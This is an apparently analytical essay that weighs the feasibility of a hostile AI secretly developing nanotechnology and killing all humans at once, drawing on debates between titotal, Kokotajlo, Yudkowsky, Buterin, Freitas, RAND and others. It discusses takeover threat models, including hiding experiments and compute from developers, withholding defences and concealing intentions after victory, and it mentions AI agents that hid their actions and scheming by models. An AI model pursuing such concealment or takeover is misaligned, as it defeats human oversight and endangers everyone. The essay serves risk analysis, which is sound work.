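titotal thinks experiments would be the main obstacle for an AI trying to build nanotechnology in secret, and he puts the problem as a dilemma. If the AI employs people in a laboratory, the work goes at human pace and won't finish within a few years. If it wants to do without people, it needs a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build, and that would probably also take more than a few years. It can't use nanotechnology to get round this, because nanotechnology is what it is trying to invent.

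He contrasts this with the game of Go, where a program can play a hundred thousand games a minute. A high-quality chemistry simulation can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer, and laboratory work adds time for deliveries, repairs and sample preparation. Researchers also spend much of their time finding out why the last experiment failed. He wrote in 2023 that no AI could yet work out that a careless colleague had been contaminating the samples.

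Kokotajlo disagreed with titotal in the comments that using people means going at human pace, because the AIs would do the thinking and people would only do the physical work. He guessed that an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or perhaps a couple of years, and a few at most, but he was imagining a million superintelligences "with an obedient human nation of servants". Both his estimate and titotal's could be right, since titotal was imagining a secret project.

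Kokotajlo also wanted to replace the question of whether the task is hard with how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more insight, computing and experiment it would take than people have managed so far. Nobody knows, so he would spread his guesses over a wide range. He expected a million superintelligences to supply the insight easily, but was unsure whether computing or experimental data would run short first.

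Suppose the task needs between 1 and 10<sup>12</sup> times as much experimentation as people have done, with every order of magnitude equally likely. A project that could do a million times as much would have a 50 per cent chance of doing enough, and one that could do only a hundred times as much would have about a 17 per cent chance. A billion times more thinking would change neither figure unless it reduced the number of experiments needed.

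Kokotajlo's approach is useful because it stops people from treating "very hard" as "never". But the answer depends almost entirely on the starting range, and he admitted that he made up his own figure of about 50 per cent. He added that if the work took ten years or more, superintelligences would probably have found a better way to take over by then. titotal also rejected the premise. He thought it a wild claim that a million superintelligences would probably exist by 2030, and he expected at least some of them to betray the others' plan in exchange for favours from people.

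### Sixty years at the current pace

titotal's estimate that nanofactories are at least 60 years away applies to "the current rate of research", and he wasn't sure that they would ever arrive. That rate was very low. The Nanofactory Collaboration had less money than it wanted and only one team doing experiments, so a rich government could probably have gone faster without any AI. The estimate also dates from before the silicon results.

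How much an AI could shorten the 60 years depends on how much of that time is laboratory work. In the table, the AI does all the thinking a thousand times faster than people would. It can speed up laboratory work by running experiments faster, running more at once, or needing fewer.

| Share of the 60 years spent on laboratory work | Laboratory work no faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
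|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 30 years | 3 years | 4 months |
| A tenth | 6 years | 8 months | 6 weeks |

The answers range from six weeks to 30 years, so the figure of 60 years can't settle the argument. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI getting its first molecular machines in about a week. Even if only a tenth of the 60 years were laboratory work, an AI would have to do that work more than 300 times faster to finish in a week, however fast it thought. Running more experiments at once would help only up to a point, because some depend on the results of earlier ones.

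No one has good figures for how much laboratory work can be sped up. Forethought's *Project Ideas*, a list of research questions about very rapid technological growth, names physical experiments among the bottlenecks that might prevent speed-ups of 10 or 100 times, and suggests research into these bottlenecks.

### AI in real laboratories

One trial has indirectly tested Kokotajlo's idea that people could do physical work for an AI. In the randomised trial, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out a series of biology tasks, either with or without help from AI models. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, which would be four people and five people if the groups were about equal in size.

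The trial suggests that advice from the AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, and that practical skill is hard to teach through a chat window. It can't rule out a modest benefit, because so few people in either group finished. It is also weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, since a superintelligence could give better instructions and hire people who already know how to do the work. But those experts would also be the people most likely to ask what the work is for.

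The second piece of evidence concerns insight. In September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The two sides disagree about how much of the discovery came from the AI and how much from data people had already collected; in neither account did the AI skip the experiments. If Anthropic is right, current AI can find things in existing evidence that experts haven't, but if the Copenhagen group is right, the AI was building on years of other people's laboratory work.

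Automated laboratories have advanced since titotal and Kokotajlo argued about them. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of making a standard test protein by about 40 per cent by choosing experiments for a robotic laboratory to run. This took more than 36,000 reactions. Robots can do some kinds of experiment faster than people can, but people had built this laboratory and still had to handle supplies. The robots were also repeating one well-understood kind of reaction, and placing single atoms in a vacuum requires different equipment. GPT-5 needed tens of thousands of trials to improve a process that already worked. A superintelligence would presumably need fewer, but the result doesn't show how many.

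### Keeping the work secret

The number of experiments also affects secrecy. If each experiment carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the plan away, an AI would have about a 90 per cent chance of remaining undetected after 100 experiments, 37 per cent after 1,000 and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. Real risks wouldn't be independent, since many experiments could share a cover story and be exposed together if it failed. Still, a plan that needs a single trip to a laboratory is much easier to hide than one that needs years of research.

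The AI might try to hide the work inside research on something else. dankrad thinks this would fail, at least in the short run, because most of what the AI needs to learn is specific to nanomachines, and unrelated experiments wouldn't reveal it. That seems right, but the AI could instead fund an ordinary-looking nanotechnology company and hide only its purpose. CBN Nano Technologies spent years on the carbon-placing research without publishing any experimental papers, and few people outside the field paid attention. Its patent filings were public, but nobody had a reason to find them alarming. The example also suggests that the work could be slow, since those years of research put only a few carbon atoms in the right places.

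The Copenhagen group's account suggests that a widely used AI might see a lot of data without commissioning any experiments, because researchers now voluntarily give AI systems their unpublished results. Whether the AI could collect and keep that data would depend on how its developer runs the system. The results would also be the ones researchers happened to want, which may not be the ones the AI needs.

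Computing is hard to hide as well. One of dankrad's commenters described a circular problem for an AI that has escaped onto the internet, which would need huge computing power to design nanotechnology but would need nanotechnology to build that computing power. An AI that stayed in its developer's data centre would have more computing power, but it would have to use it for its own project without the developer noticing.

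Kokotajlo conceded that secrecy would probably make the work "significantly harder", because the AIs couldn't do as much research, though he thought they would still manage some. He added that he had never claimed they would work covertly. That is a large concession, because a sudden strike would depend on secrecy. His estimate of about 50 per cent assumed a million superintelligences with a whole country working for them, while the AI in Yudkowsky's story has an internet connection and one person who doesn't know what he is helping to make. Kokotajlo never gave a figure for that case.

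titotal thought that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project if they bothered to look. He also doubted that an obedient nation would keep the secret, since somebody in it would surely warn the rest of the world. The AIs could prevent that if they had some power to control minds, he added, but then they would hardly need nanotechnology. Kokotajlo said he was happy to discuss the point later, and the exchange ended there.

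## Could everyone be reached and killed at the same moment?

To kill everyone in the same second, an AI that had secretly built its first working replicator would still need enough copies, a way to get them to every person, and a way to synchronize the deaths. Exponential growth supplies only the copies, though people often treat it as accounting for all three.

### Enough copies

After 33 doublings, one replicator becomes about 8.6 billion, slightly more than one for every person alive. After 73, there are enough for a trillion per person. Those 73 doublings would take about 20 hours at Drexler's illustrative rate of one every thousand seconds, or about ten weeks at one a day. If an AI turned out to need a thousand times as many replicators, it would have to wait for only ten more doublings.

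A trillion machines per person might not be enough to kill everyone at the same moment. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that killing a person in one second would take about five trillion machines, each two thousandths of a millimetre across. He calculated that 100 million machines would take about 60 years. He assumed that the machines destroy tissue mechanically, so a different design might need far fewer. Self-replicating machines would need only three more doublings to get from one trillion per person to five trillion.

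Collecting materials and energy is a bigger problem than the number of doublings. Freitas found that machines of this size that run on air and sunlight, like those in "AGI Ruin", would need about 3.4 hours per doubling to collect enough carbon from the air and between 3 and 15 hours to collect enough sunlight. At those rates, 73 doublings take between ten days and six weeks. These figures assume machines made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which Freitas thought possible in theory but very difficult. Existing designs also use sulphur, and he calculated that machines using living things and rock as raw material might copy themselves up to 41 times more slowly while they collected enough of it.

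None of this rules out making enough copies within a few months. A trillion machines of this size would weigh about 8 grams and, by Freitas's figures, building them would take about as much energy as a small bar of chocolate contains.

### Would the heat give them away?

Building anything molecule by molecule gives off heat. Freitas used Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules per kilogram of new machines to ask how quickly grey goo could turn the living world into copies of itself without its heat revealing it. This would take about 20 months if the goo warmed the Earth by no more than about 4°C, which he thought was close to what climate monitoring would immediately detect. It would take about seven months if the average temperature rose to 27°C.

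The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 20 months covers only the last doubling, while the seven months covers the whole period in which heat limits growth. By the rule Freitas used for the seven-month figure, the slower attack would take more than three years.

The programmer Hal Finney thought the slow attack made no sense, because an attacker would take 20 months only if it expected the goo to eat the entire biosphere without anyone noticing (Finney 2000, *Freitas on Gray Goo*). He also questioned the figure of 100 megajoules, since green plants manage with 38 and a stealthy attacker would waste as little energy as possible. At 10 megajoules, seven months would become about three weeks.

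Neither figure matters much for a sudden strike. In Freitas's seven-month example, heat starts to limit growth only once the machines weigh about 50 million tonnes. A trillion machines for every person on Earth would weigh about 67,000 tonnes. If they doubled every 3.4 hours, even the last doubling would give off only about 1.4 per cent as much heat as human energy use does. An AI that wanted only to kill people, not to consume forests as well, could stop making machines long before they warmed the planet.

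Someone looking for the machines might still find them. Spread evenly through the atmosphere, they would number about 1,800 per cubic metre, more than the bacteria Freitas lists for outdoor air. But the same cubic metre contains at least 20 million specks of dust, so a monitor would have to distinguish the machines from the dust. They might be easier to spot inside people, because a trillion machines in one person's blood would be about as numerous as platelets, the clotting particles that hospitals count in an ordinary blood test.

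Freitas hoped that defenders with their own machines would do much better than this. He argued that they could prepare in advance, concentrate on fighting while the attackers also had to copy themselves and hide, and destroy a machine with fewer resources than an attacker needed to build one. He calculated that about a thousand billion billion monitoring machines, with a total volume of 1,000 cubic metres, could inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year.

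Finney objected that such a system would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that Freitas had matched it against attackers less efficient than plants. He wrote that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over by the time anyone had built the system. He also thought Freitas treated detection as most of the problem and defence as easy.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that Finney was "right about everything" except his complaint about the paper's title. He doubted that military replicators would wait for defenders to sweep them up. If the defenders' machines could detect the attackers, he asked, why couldn't the attackers detect the defenders' machines and hide? He compared Freitas's reasoning to concluding that the internet is secure because computers reliably reject wrong passwords. He also noticed that Freitas had assumed a single radiation strike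 would disable a machine. That assumption is cautious when proving that such machines can work, but not when setting an upper limit on how fast they can multiply.

Finney and Yudkowsky seem right that Freitas compared advanced defenders with primitive attackers. But a story in which an AI invents perfect machines while people have nothing better than satellites and blood tests has the opposite bias. A later book, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, summarises Freitas's conclusion more modestly, saying that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

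### Reaching every person

Freitas estimated that machines starting in one place and drifting at average wind speed would take about a month to cover the globe. More starting points would shorten that time, but machines that covered the globe would not necessarily reach every person.

If machines reached people at random and everyone had the same chance, an average of 23 machines per person would leave, on average, less than one person in the world with none. In reality, people's chances differ, so even a trillion per person might not be enough. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, lives or works somewhere that lets in only a trillionth of what everyone else receives. If everyone else received a trillion machines each, these people would get one each on average, and about 3,000 of them would get none. The AI's success depends on the people who are hardest to reach,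 and making more machines for everyone else does little to reach them.

If a machine could copy itself inside the body, only one would need to reach each person, since 40 doublings turn one into a trillion. The machines would need an energy source other than sunlight, and those in the people reached last would still have to multiply to a lethal number by the appointed time.

### What "the same second" requires

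No set of timers agrees perfectly. Engineers measure the spread of timing errors with the standard deviation, and if the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average. In a group of a hundred people, the first and last deaths would typically be about five standard deviations apart. Among 8 billion people, extreme errors are more likely to occur, so the gap would be about 12.7 standard deviations.

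For everyone to die within one second, the standard deviation of the times at which the timers go off must be about 0.08 seconds. If the timers have been running for 30 days, that is an error of 3 parts in 100 million.

| Standard deviation in time of death | First death to last, among 8 billion people | Standard deviation as a share of a 30-day timer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 seconds | 1 second | 3 in 100 million |
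| 5 seconds | 1 minute | 2 in a million |
| 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1 in 9,000 |
| 1 hour | 13 hours | 1 in 720 |
| 1 day | 13 days | 1 in 30 |

According to *What does the accuracy of a watch mean?*, a page from the Japanese watch industry's association (JCWA), an ordinary quartz watch is accurate to within 20 seconds a month. The scenario requires a clock about 250 times more accurate. The first portable quartz clock, which went on sale in 1938, was almost accurate enough, but it weighed 46 kilograms, and the scenario's clock would have to fit inside a machine smaller than a cell.

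However, 8 billion ordinary watches that never drifted by more than 20 seconds would all reach the appointed time within 40 seconds of each other. If Yudkowsky had written "within the same minute", his scenario would have required timers no more accurate than a cheap watch, though they would still have had to be smaller.

Having many machines in each body would also help, because independent errors average out. If each person carried a trillion timers, each wrong by about 20 seconds in a random direction, the moment when half of them had acted would hardly differ from one person to the next. But many clocks run faster or slower as the temperature changes, so a fever might make all of a person's machines wrong in the same direction, and that error wouldn't average out. People would also differ in how quickly they died after the machines acted, which no timer can correct.

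Machines in different people could correct their clock errors by regularly comparing times. If their clocks were as good as a quartz watch, they would have to do this within about three hours of the strike. Killing everyone at literally the same moment would therefore require machines that coordinate across the whole planet, and their communication would be another thing people could detect.

The claim that everyone would die within hours is much weaker than the claim that everyone would die at the same moment. If times of death had a standard deviation of half an hour, all the deaths would fall within about six and a half hours, and timers running for a month would need to be accurate only to 1 part in 1,400. That spread would also give some warning, since about 2,300 people would die more than two and a half hours before the average person. It is unclear whether anyone could do something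 useful in that time.

All these figures assume a bell curve even at its far ends, which favors the attacker. If the machines failed in one person in a billion, eight people would still be alive.

### Why ordinary disease is so uneven

People infected at the same time can fall ill weeks apart. In 1914, 93 people caught typhoid from the same dish of spaghetti at a church dinner in Hanford, California. They fell ill between 3 and 29 days later, most commonly after six days (Ottino-Loffler, Scott and Strogatz, 2017, *Evolutionary dynamics of incubation periods*).

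Incubation periods, the times between infection and the first symptoms, tend to be lopsided, with some people falling ill much later than most. *Early efforts in modeling the incubation period of infectious diseases* credits the American epidemiologist Philip Sartwell with finding that these periods are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Sartwell measured the spread with a "dispersion factor". If the typical period is ten days and the factor is 1.5, about two-thirds of people fall ill between roughly day 7 (10 ÷ 1.5) and day 15 (10 × 1.5) after infection.

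Ottino-Loffler and colleagues give factors of about 1.1 to 1.5 for human diseases. Applied to 8 billion people infected at the same moment, with a typical period of ten days, these produce very different results:

| Dispersion factor | First person ill | Last person ill |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Day 5 or 6 | Day 18 |
| 1.5 | Within a day | After about four months |

With a factor of 1.5, a thousand people would already be ill just over a day after infection. These times run only to the first symptoms, and deaths would follow at different speeds. Real people would also not all catch the disease at the same moment.

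An AI could give everyone the same dose to reduce the spread in when people fall ill, but Ottino-Loffler and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Sartwell found roughly the same pattern in laboratory monkeys that had all received identical doses of one strain of polio virus. In the researchers' model, invading cells replace healthy ones at random. Near the end, most attempts land on cells already replaced, much as someone who has nearly completed a card collection keeps getting duplicates. The time needed to finish varies a lot, so two equally healthy people given equal doses can fall ill at quite different times by chance alone. The researchers say their model fits bacteria and cancers better than viruses.

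A scenario that relies on ordinary disease can't have everyone die at the same moment. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by giving its AI a separate way to control when people die, and it claims only that most people die within hours. The plausibility of its ending depends on this invented mechanism, which the history of natural epidemics doesn't support.

### Would the defenders stand still?

In July 2025, Buterin criticised that ending on more than biological grounds. He accepted the scenario's timetable for the sake of argument, though he expects superhuman AI to take longer, and didn't dispute that the AI might be hostile. He rejected the assumption that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. The same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest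 can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

He roughly estimated that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. He put the overall reduction at perhaps 10 to 20 times and said this would stop even measles, but that is true only near the top of his range. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 brings this down to one or fewer, so the outbreak dies out, but dividing by 10 leaves 1.2 to 1.8, so it keeps growing.

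Buterin argued that a good chance of even partial failure would discourage an already powerful AI from attacking, though he didn't promise that people would win such a war. This fits with Yudkowsky's own reasoning about an AI that waits until it is nearly certain to win. For the defences to work, Buterin said, local authorities must control their own security instead of relying on the hostile AI, the AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and it must not persuade people that they have nothing to defend against. He thought all three conditions were achievable, partly because people could have their own AIs to find software flaws and warn them when another AI was manipulating them.

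Kokotajlo agreed that these conditions could prevent a single decisive strike, but denied that they would save humanity. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to robot armies built by the world's two largest economies.

He rejected Buterin's assumption that someone trustworthy would control the second-strongest AI. In his scenario, the leading companies have bought, merged with or crushed their rivals by then, so the new technology belongs to AIs working together against people. He thought a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

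Others in the discussion questioned different assumptions:

- Abram Demski relied partly on a form of the lower-bound argument, that a superintelligence would probably have a better plan. He added that people would be getting their defences from the very AIs they needed protection from, which could supply poor ones.
- Tom Davidson rejected the idea that a six-month lead is decisive, since building physical infrastructure takes years. He also doubted that an AI could withhold defences unnoticed. A company could ask both its AI and human experts for their 50 best ideas, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one.
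- Lukas Finnveden questioned whether several competing AIs would protect anyone, because they might all be misaligned and agree to divide the world between them. Davidson answered that people could reward one of them for exposing the others.
- Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, challenged the general hope that defences will arrive in time, again citing the weak response to Covid-19.

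Kokotajlo replied to Davidson's test that an AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. Some employees might conclude that the AI was hostile, but they wouldn't convince enough colleagues. That seems plausible for a company whose leaders already trust the AI. When Finnveden pointed out that a whole company determined to build defences would have much more influence, Kokotajlo accepted that this was a different situation.

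Buterin's argument applies less well to "AGI Ruin". He assumes years of rapid progress that everyone can see and use, whereas the AI Yudkowsky describes strikes before the world has changed much, when people have only their present defences. But striking early would also give the AI less time to sabotage those defences or win anyone's trust.

Kokotajlo invited Buterin to write his own version of the story, ending around 2035, in which the hostile AIs fail. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who would build the defensive tools, because nobody in the scenario can build them until 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be undermining them. He added that he hoped he was wrong.

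## Would anyone survive?

If a sudden strike killed 99.99 per cent of humanity, more than 800,000 people would still be alive. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research institute RAND, uses this figure in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) to explain why extinction is much harder to cause than mass death. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually restore the species.

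There are about 8.2 billion people, so an attack that left 3,000 alive would have missed only one person in 2.7 million. It would kill less than 0.01 per cent more people than the attack that killed 99.99 per cent. But those additional deaths would be the hardest to cause, since the survivors would tend to be the people hardest to reach.

Strictly, humans are not extinct while anyone is alive. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a population that can no longer sustain itself from one that has disappeared, and a population might take a lifetime to go from the first state to the second. The completeness claim is a little easier to satisfy, because it requires only that no surviving group can rebuild the population. How much easier depends on how many people a group would need to do that.

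### How many people are enough?

Conservation biologists call this number the minimum viable population. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* defines it as the size above which a population can persist for a specified time with a specified probability. Even for a single species, the number therefore depends on the time and probability chosen. A population with a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century can be smaller than one with a 99 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

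The best-known guideline is the 50/500 rule. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, dates it to 1980. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time* explains, in discussing chimpanzees, that a population of 50 should avoid rapid inbreeding in the short term and one of 500 should keep enough genetic variety to adapt to new conditions.

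Both numbers are effective population sizes, not head counts. A population's effective size is roughly the size of an idealised population, in which everyone is equally likely to have children, that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. In an idealised population of N individuals, inbreeding grows by about 1/(2N) per generation, which is 1 per cent for 50 individuals and 0.1 per cent for 500.

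A real population has to be bigger than its effective size, because some members have many children and others have none. The freshwater-fish study cites a recommendation of five to ten times the effective size, which would mean 250 to 500 people in the short term and 2,500 to 5,000 in the long term. According to *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, some biologists now want to double both thresholds. Others think the old ones are high enough. Doubling would raise the long-term figure to as many as 10,000 people.

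Direct estimates for animals disagree just as much. The fish study cites a literature review that put the minimum in the hundreds and an analysis that found a median minimum of 5,816 adults across 102 vertebrate populations.

A few researchers have estimated how many people a lasting population needs, mostly for voyages to other stars. *Computing the minimal crew* (2018), co-written by the astrophysicist Frédéric Marin, simulated a 6,300-year journey and found that every voyage succeeded with a crew of 98. But this crew followed strict rules, based on yearly assessments of the population, that limited how many children people had and with whom. *World ships* (2020) compares Marin's result with an earlier figure from the anthropologist Cameron Smith, who recommended sending 14,000 people.

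*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* examines why the Neanderthals died out. It simulates populations that started with between 50 and 5,000 members. In simulations where inbreeding did about as much harm as it does in modern humans, only the populations of 50 risked extinction from inbreeding and chance. Allee effects, the other cause in the title, are the extra difficulties that come with a small population, such as finding a partner or enough people to hunt with.

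| Estimate | People needed | Equivalent to one survivor in |
|---|---|---|
| Marin's starship, with managed breeding | 98 | 84 million |
| 50/500 rule, short term | 250 to 500 | 16 to 33 million |
| 50/500 rule, long term | 2,500 to 5,000 | 1.6 to 3.3 million |
| Median of 102 vertebrate populations | 5,816 adults | 1.4 million |
| Smith's starship | 14,000 | 590,000 |

Vermeer's "few thousand" is well within this range, but the highest figure is more than 140 times the lowest. This uncertainty matters less to an attacker than to a biologist. Even if humanity needed 14,000 survivors, the attacker could miss no more than one person in 590,000. Killing 99.99 per cent of people would leave one in 10,000 alive.

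None of these numbers guarantees survival. In a review of *On the brink between extinction and persistence*, the ecologist Mark Schwartz warned that a minimum viable population sounds like a bullet-proof estimate and encourages managers to let a species fall to that level, where mistakes are especially harmful. He was thinking of wildlife and fisheries, but 5,000 human survivors could also die out after a few bad years.

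### Scattered survivors

The table also assumes that the survivors are together. After a worldwide attack, they would probably be in small groups, many unaware of the others.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Rodriguez estimates that such groups would need only 100 to 1,000 people to be genetically viable, if the sexes were reasonably balanced. She doesn't think a smaller population would be certain to die out. Her example is the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. But those 350 lived among large societies and didn't have to rebuild farming and trade by themselves.

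Yet Rodriguez expects extinction to become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, far above her genetic minimum. At that size, she thinks failed crops and natural disasters might wipe out the remaining groups. If she is right, Vermeer's few thousand people probably wouldn't restore the species, even though they could.

Rodriguez is much more hopeful about 800,000 survivors, even with badly damaged infrastructure and a temporarily altered climate. If they lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Leftover supplies would probably keep them alive for more than a decade while they learned to feed themselves. She estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, so if the deaths fell evenly, 100,000 to 200,000 of the survivors would already know how to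 grow their own food. With 8,000 survivors, there would be only 1,000 to 2,000 such farmers, and bands of ten would be about ten times as far apart.

Local knowledge can matter more for survival than fitness or equipment. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than a hundred well-supplied explorers died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit there had for thousands of years. If an attack missed mainly remote places, more of the survivors would be like the Inuit than like the explorers, which should improve the survivors' chances.

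She also calculated how badly the groups would have to do for all of them to die out. Her figures for 800,000 survivors include these:

| Groups | Chance that any one group dies out | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

The results assume that each group survives or dies independently of the others. Rodriguez finds this reasonable because a drought or local outbreak rarely affects a whole continent, let alone all of them. The assumption would be poor if a hostile AI were still running. If the AI had a 20 per cent chance of finding and killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 20 per cent, however many groups there were.

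Rodriguez calls her analysis a first step and deliberately left second catastrophes out of it. She says she spent only about an hour on the part about natural disasters. Her estimates are most useful for scenarios in which the AI stops working or stops targeting the survivors after the strike.

### What RAND tested

Vermeer's article describes a study he did at RAND with two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, which RAND published in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. Then they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count catastrophes from which survivors could recover.

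RAND researchers examined three existing technologies often named as threats to human survival. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their report's conclusion about each.

- **Nuclear weapons:** the researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with them, and Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if it launched every warhead in the world.
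- **Disease:** they could not determine whether an AI was likely to cause extinction this way, but they could not rule it out.
- **Deliberate heating of the planet:** they judged this a true extinction threat, though they found it unclear what an AI would contribute.

The heating scenario comes closest to disproving the researchers' hypothesis, but it would be slow rather than sudden, and they weren't sure that it needed an AI at all.

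The limit on disease that Vermeer stresses most is that some communities would inevitably isolate themselves from a pandemic that threatened the whole species, and the AI would somehow have to kill them too. A sudden strike is supposed to give nobody time to react. That would work against communities that isolate themselves after hearing the news, but not against those that were already cut off.

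The researchers concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about in any of these ways and could not happen by accident. They listed four things an AI would need:

1. The aim of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the key physical systems behind the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
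4. The ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

They thought an AI that lacked any one of the four would fail. Still, Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He notes that developers have already observed a capacity for scheming and deception. He wrote this more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI agents tried to hide some of their actions.

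The first requirement fits the three technologies better than AI in general. Vermeer's team thought that collapse alone would leave survivors, so something would have to hunt them down deliberately. But in Bostrom's alternative scenario, an AI could cause extinction without intending to, by taking more and more land for power plants and computers until they covered the Earth.

The study also did not test new technologies. Vermeer mentions people who expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, but he and his colleagues did not examine whether that would work. Their hypothesis covered any tools an AI might have, and the three existing ones they studied are a small sample. Yudkowsky could accept every finding in the study and still believe in his self-copying machines. But the findings make his argument depend more on those machines, because they suggest that it would be hard to cause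 extinction with existing weapons.

Studying each technology separately may also make extinction look harder than it is. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable, a capable attacker might realistically combine several methods. The researchers add that even a surviving population large enough to recover would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, natural or otherwise, so they don't treat a few thousand survivors as proof that the species is safe.

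### Killing the rest later

The following month the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to human survival, published a reply. The group agreed with RAND that the important question is what an AI can do, but thought the researchers had chosen the wrong threshold. It argued that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects, and instead show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. An AI that had gained lasting control this way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, so its first attack would not have to kill everyone.

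The Observatory's example was the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly one in 8,000. At the same ratio, the whole world would surrender after about a million deaths.

The Dutch example supports the general point that control doesn't require killing everybody, but the ratio probably doesn't carry over to an AI. Most of the Dutch could expect to live if they surrendered. People who thought an AI meant to kill them all would have no such reason to stop fighting, so the AI would have to keep hiding its intentions after it had won. The Dutch government also escaped to London, and the occupation ended after five years because other countries were still fighting, whereas an AI would need control that nobody outside it could reverse.

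A reader of the reply complained that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, because RAND had chosen to study only methods that could kill everyone. The complaint has some merit, since RAND asked whether particular weapons could cause extinction and the Observatory answered that an AI might not need to rely on them. Both could be right. But Vermeer also used the study to argue against shutting down AI development, and a route to extinction that the study left out matters a good deal to that argument.

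If the Observatory is right about control, killing everyone becomes much easier, because the AI can keep trying instead of having to reach everybody at the first attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800,000 people survive the first attack and that their population would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year. If the AI killed half of those remaining each year, nobody would be left after about 20 years. If it killed a tenth each year, it would need about 160 years. If it killed only one in a hundred, the population would go on growing. An imperfect weapon would therefore be enough, provided the AI kept killing people faster than they had children until nobody was left.

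Everyone then doesn't need to die at the same moment, because people who have permanently lost control can't do much with a warning. The Observatory's account makes extinction more plausible but gives up simultaneous death, the most distinctive part of Yudkowsky's scenario.

An AI with lasting control would also no longer be threatened by a rival built by humans, so it could leave people alive. The Observatory says only that such an AI could cause extinction "if desired".

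Someone who believes in a sudden strike could borrow the Observatory's argument and say that the AI would kill any survivors later. The AI could do that only if it kept running after the strike killed the people who operated its power stations.

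## Could the AI keep running once people were gone?

An AI that killed everyone in a society like today's probably wouldn't keep running for long, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading. In its reply to "AGI Ruin", the group points out that people could lose a conflict with an AI without the AI winning it. People run the power plants, and they make and fit the spare parts. The processors that AI systems run on last about five to seven years, and their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few companies at each step. Much of the knowledge involved is in engineers' heads. AI Impacts compares killing all these people to murder-suicide, because the AI would destroy what keeps it running.

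The electricity would fail within days, but the chips could last for years. An AI that kept its power on through the first week or two would have much longer to solve its other problems.

### The first few days

A power grid works only while supply matches demand, and people step in when it doesn't. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas raised demand for electricity while the cold disabled some power plants. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) explains that Texas had to disconnect customers to reduce demand.

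The most detailed estimate of what would happen with nobody at the controls comes from a newspaper column, *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* The estimate covers the United States and Canada, and Una bases it on many months spent in power station control rooms.

| Power station | How long it might run unattended |
|---|---|
| Coal | Many would shut down within 12 to 18 hours |
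| Natural gas | About one to three days |
| Nuclear | Perhaps a few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks |

The grid would fail before many of these plants did, because each plant that shuts down puts more strain on the rest. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants in the United States and Canada shut down within a few hours, even though operators were working to stop it. Una guessed that most of the two countries would lose power within 24 hours, apart from a few rural areas near dams. Coal supplied about half of American electricity then and supplies much less now, while wind and solar have grown, so more areas might keep power today.

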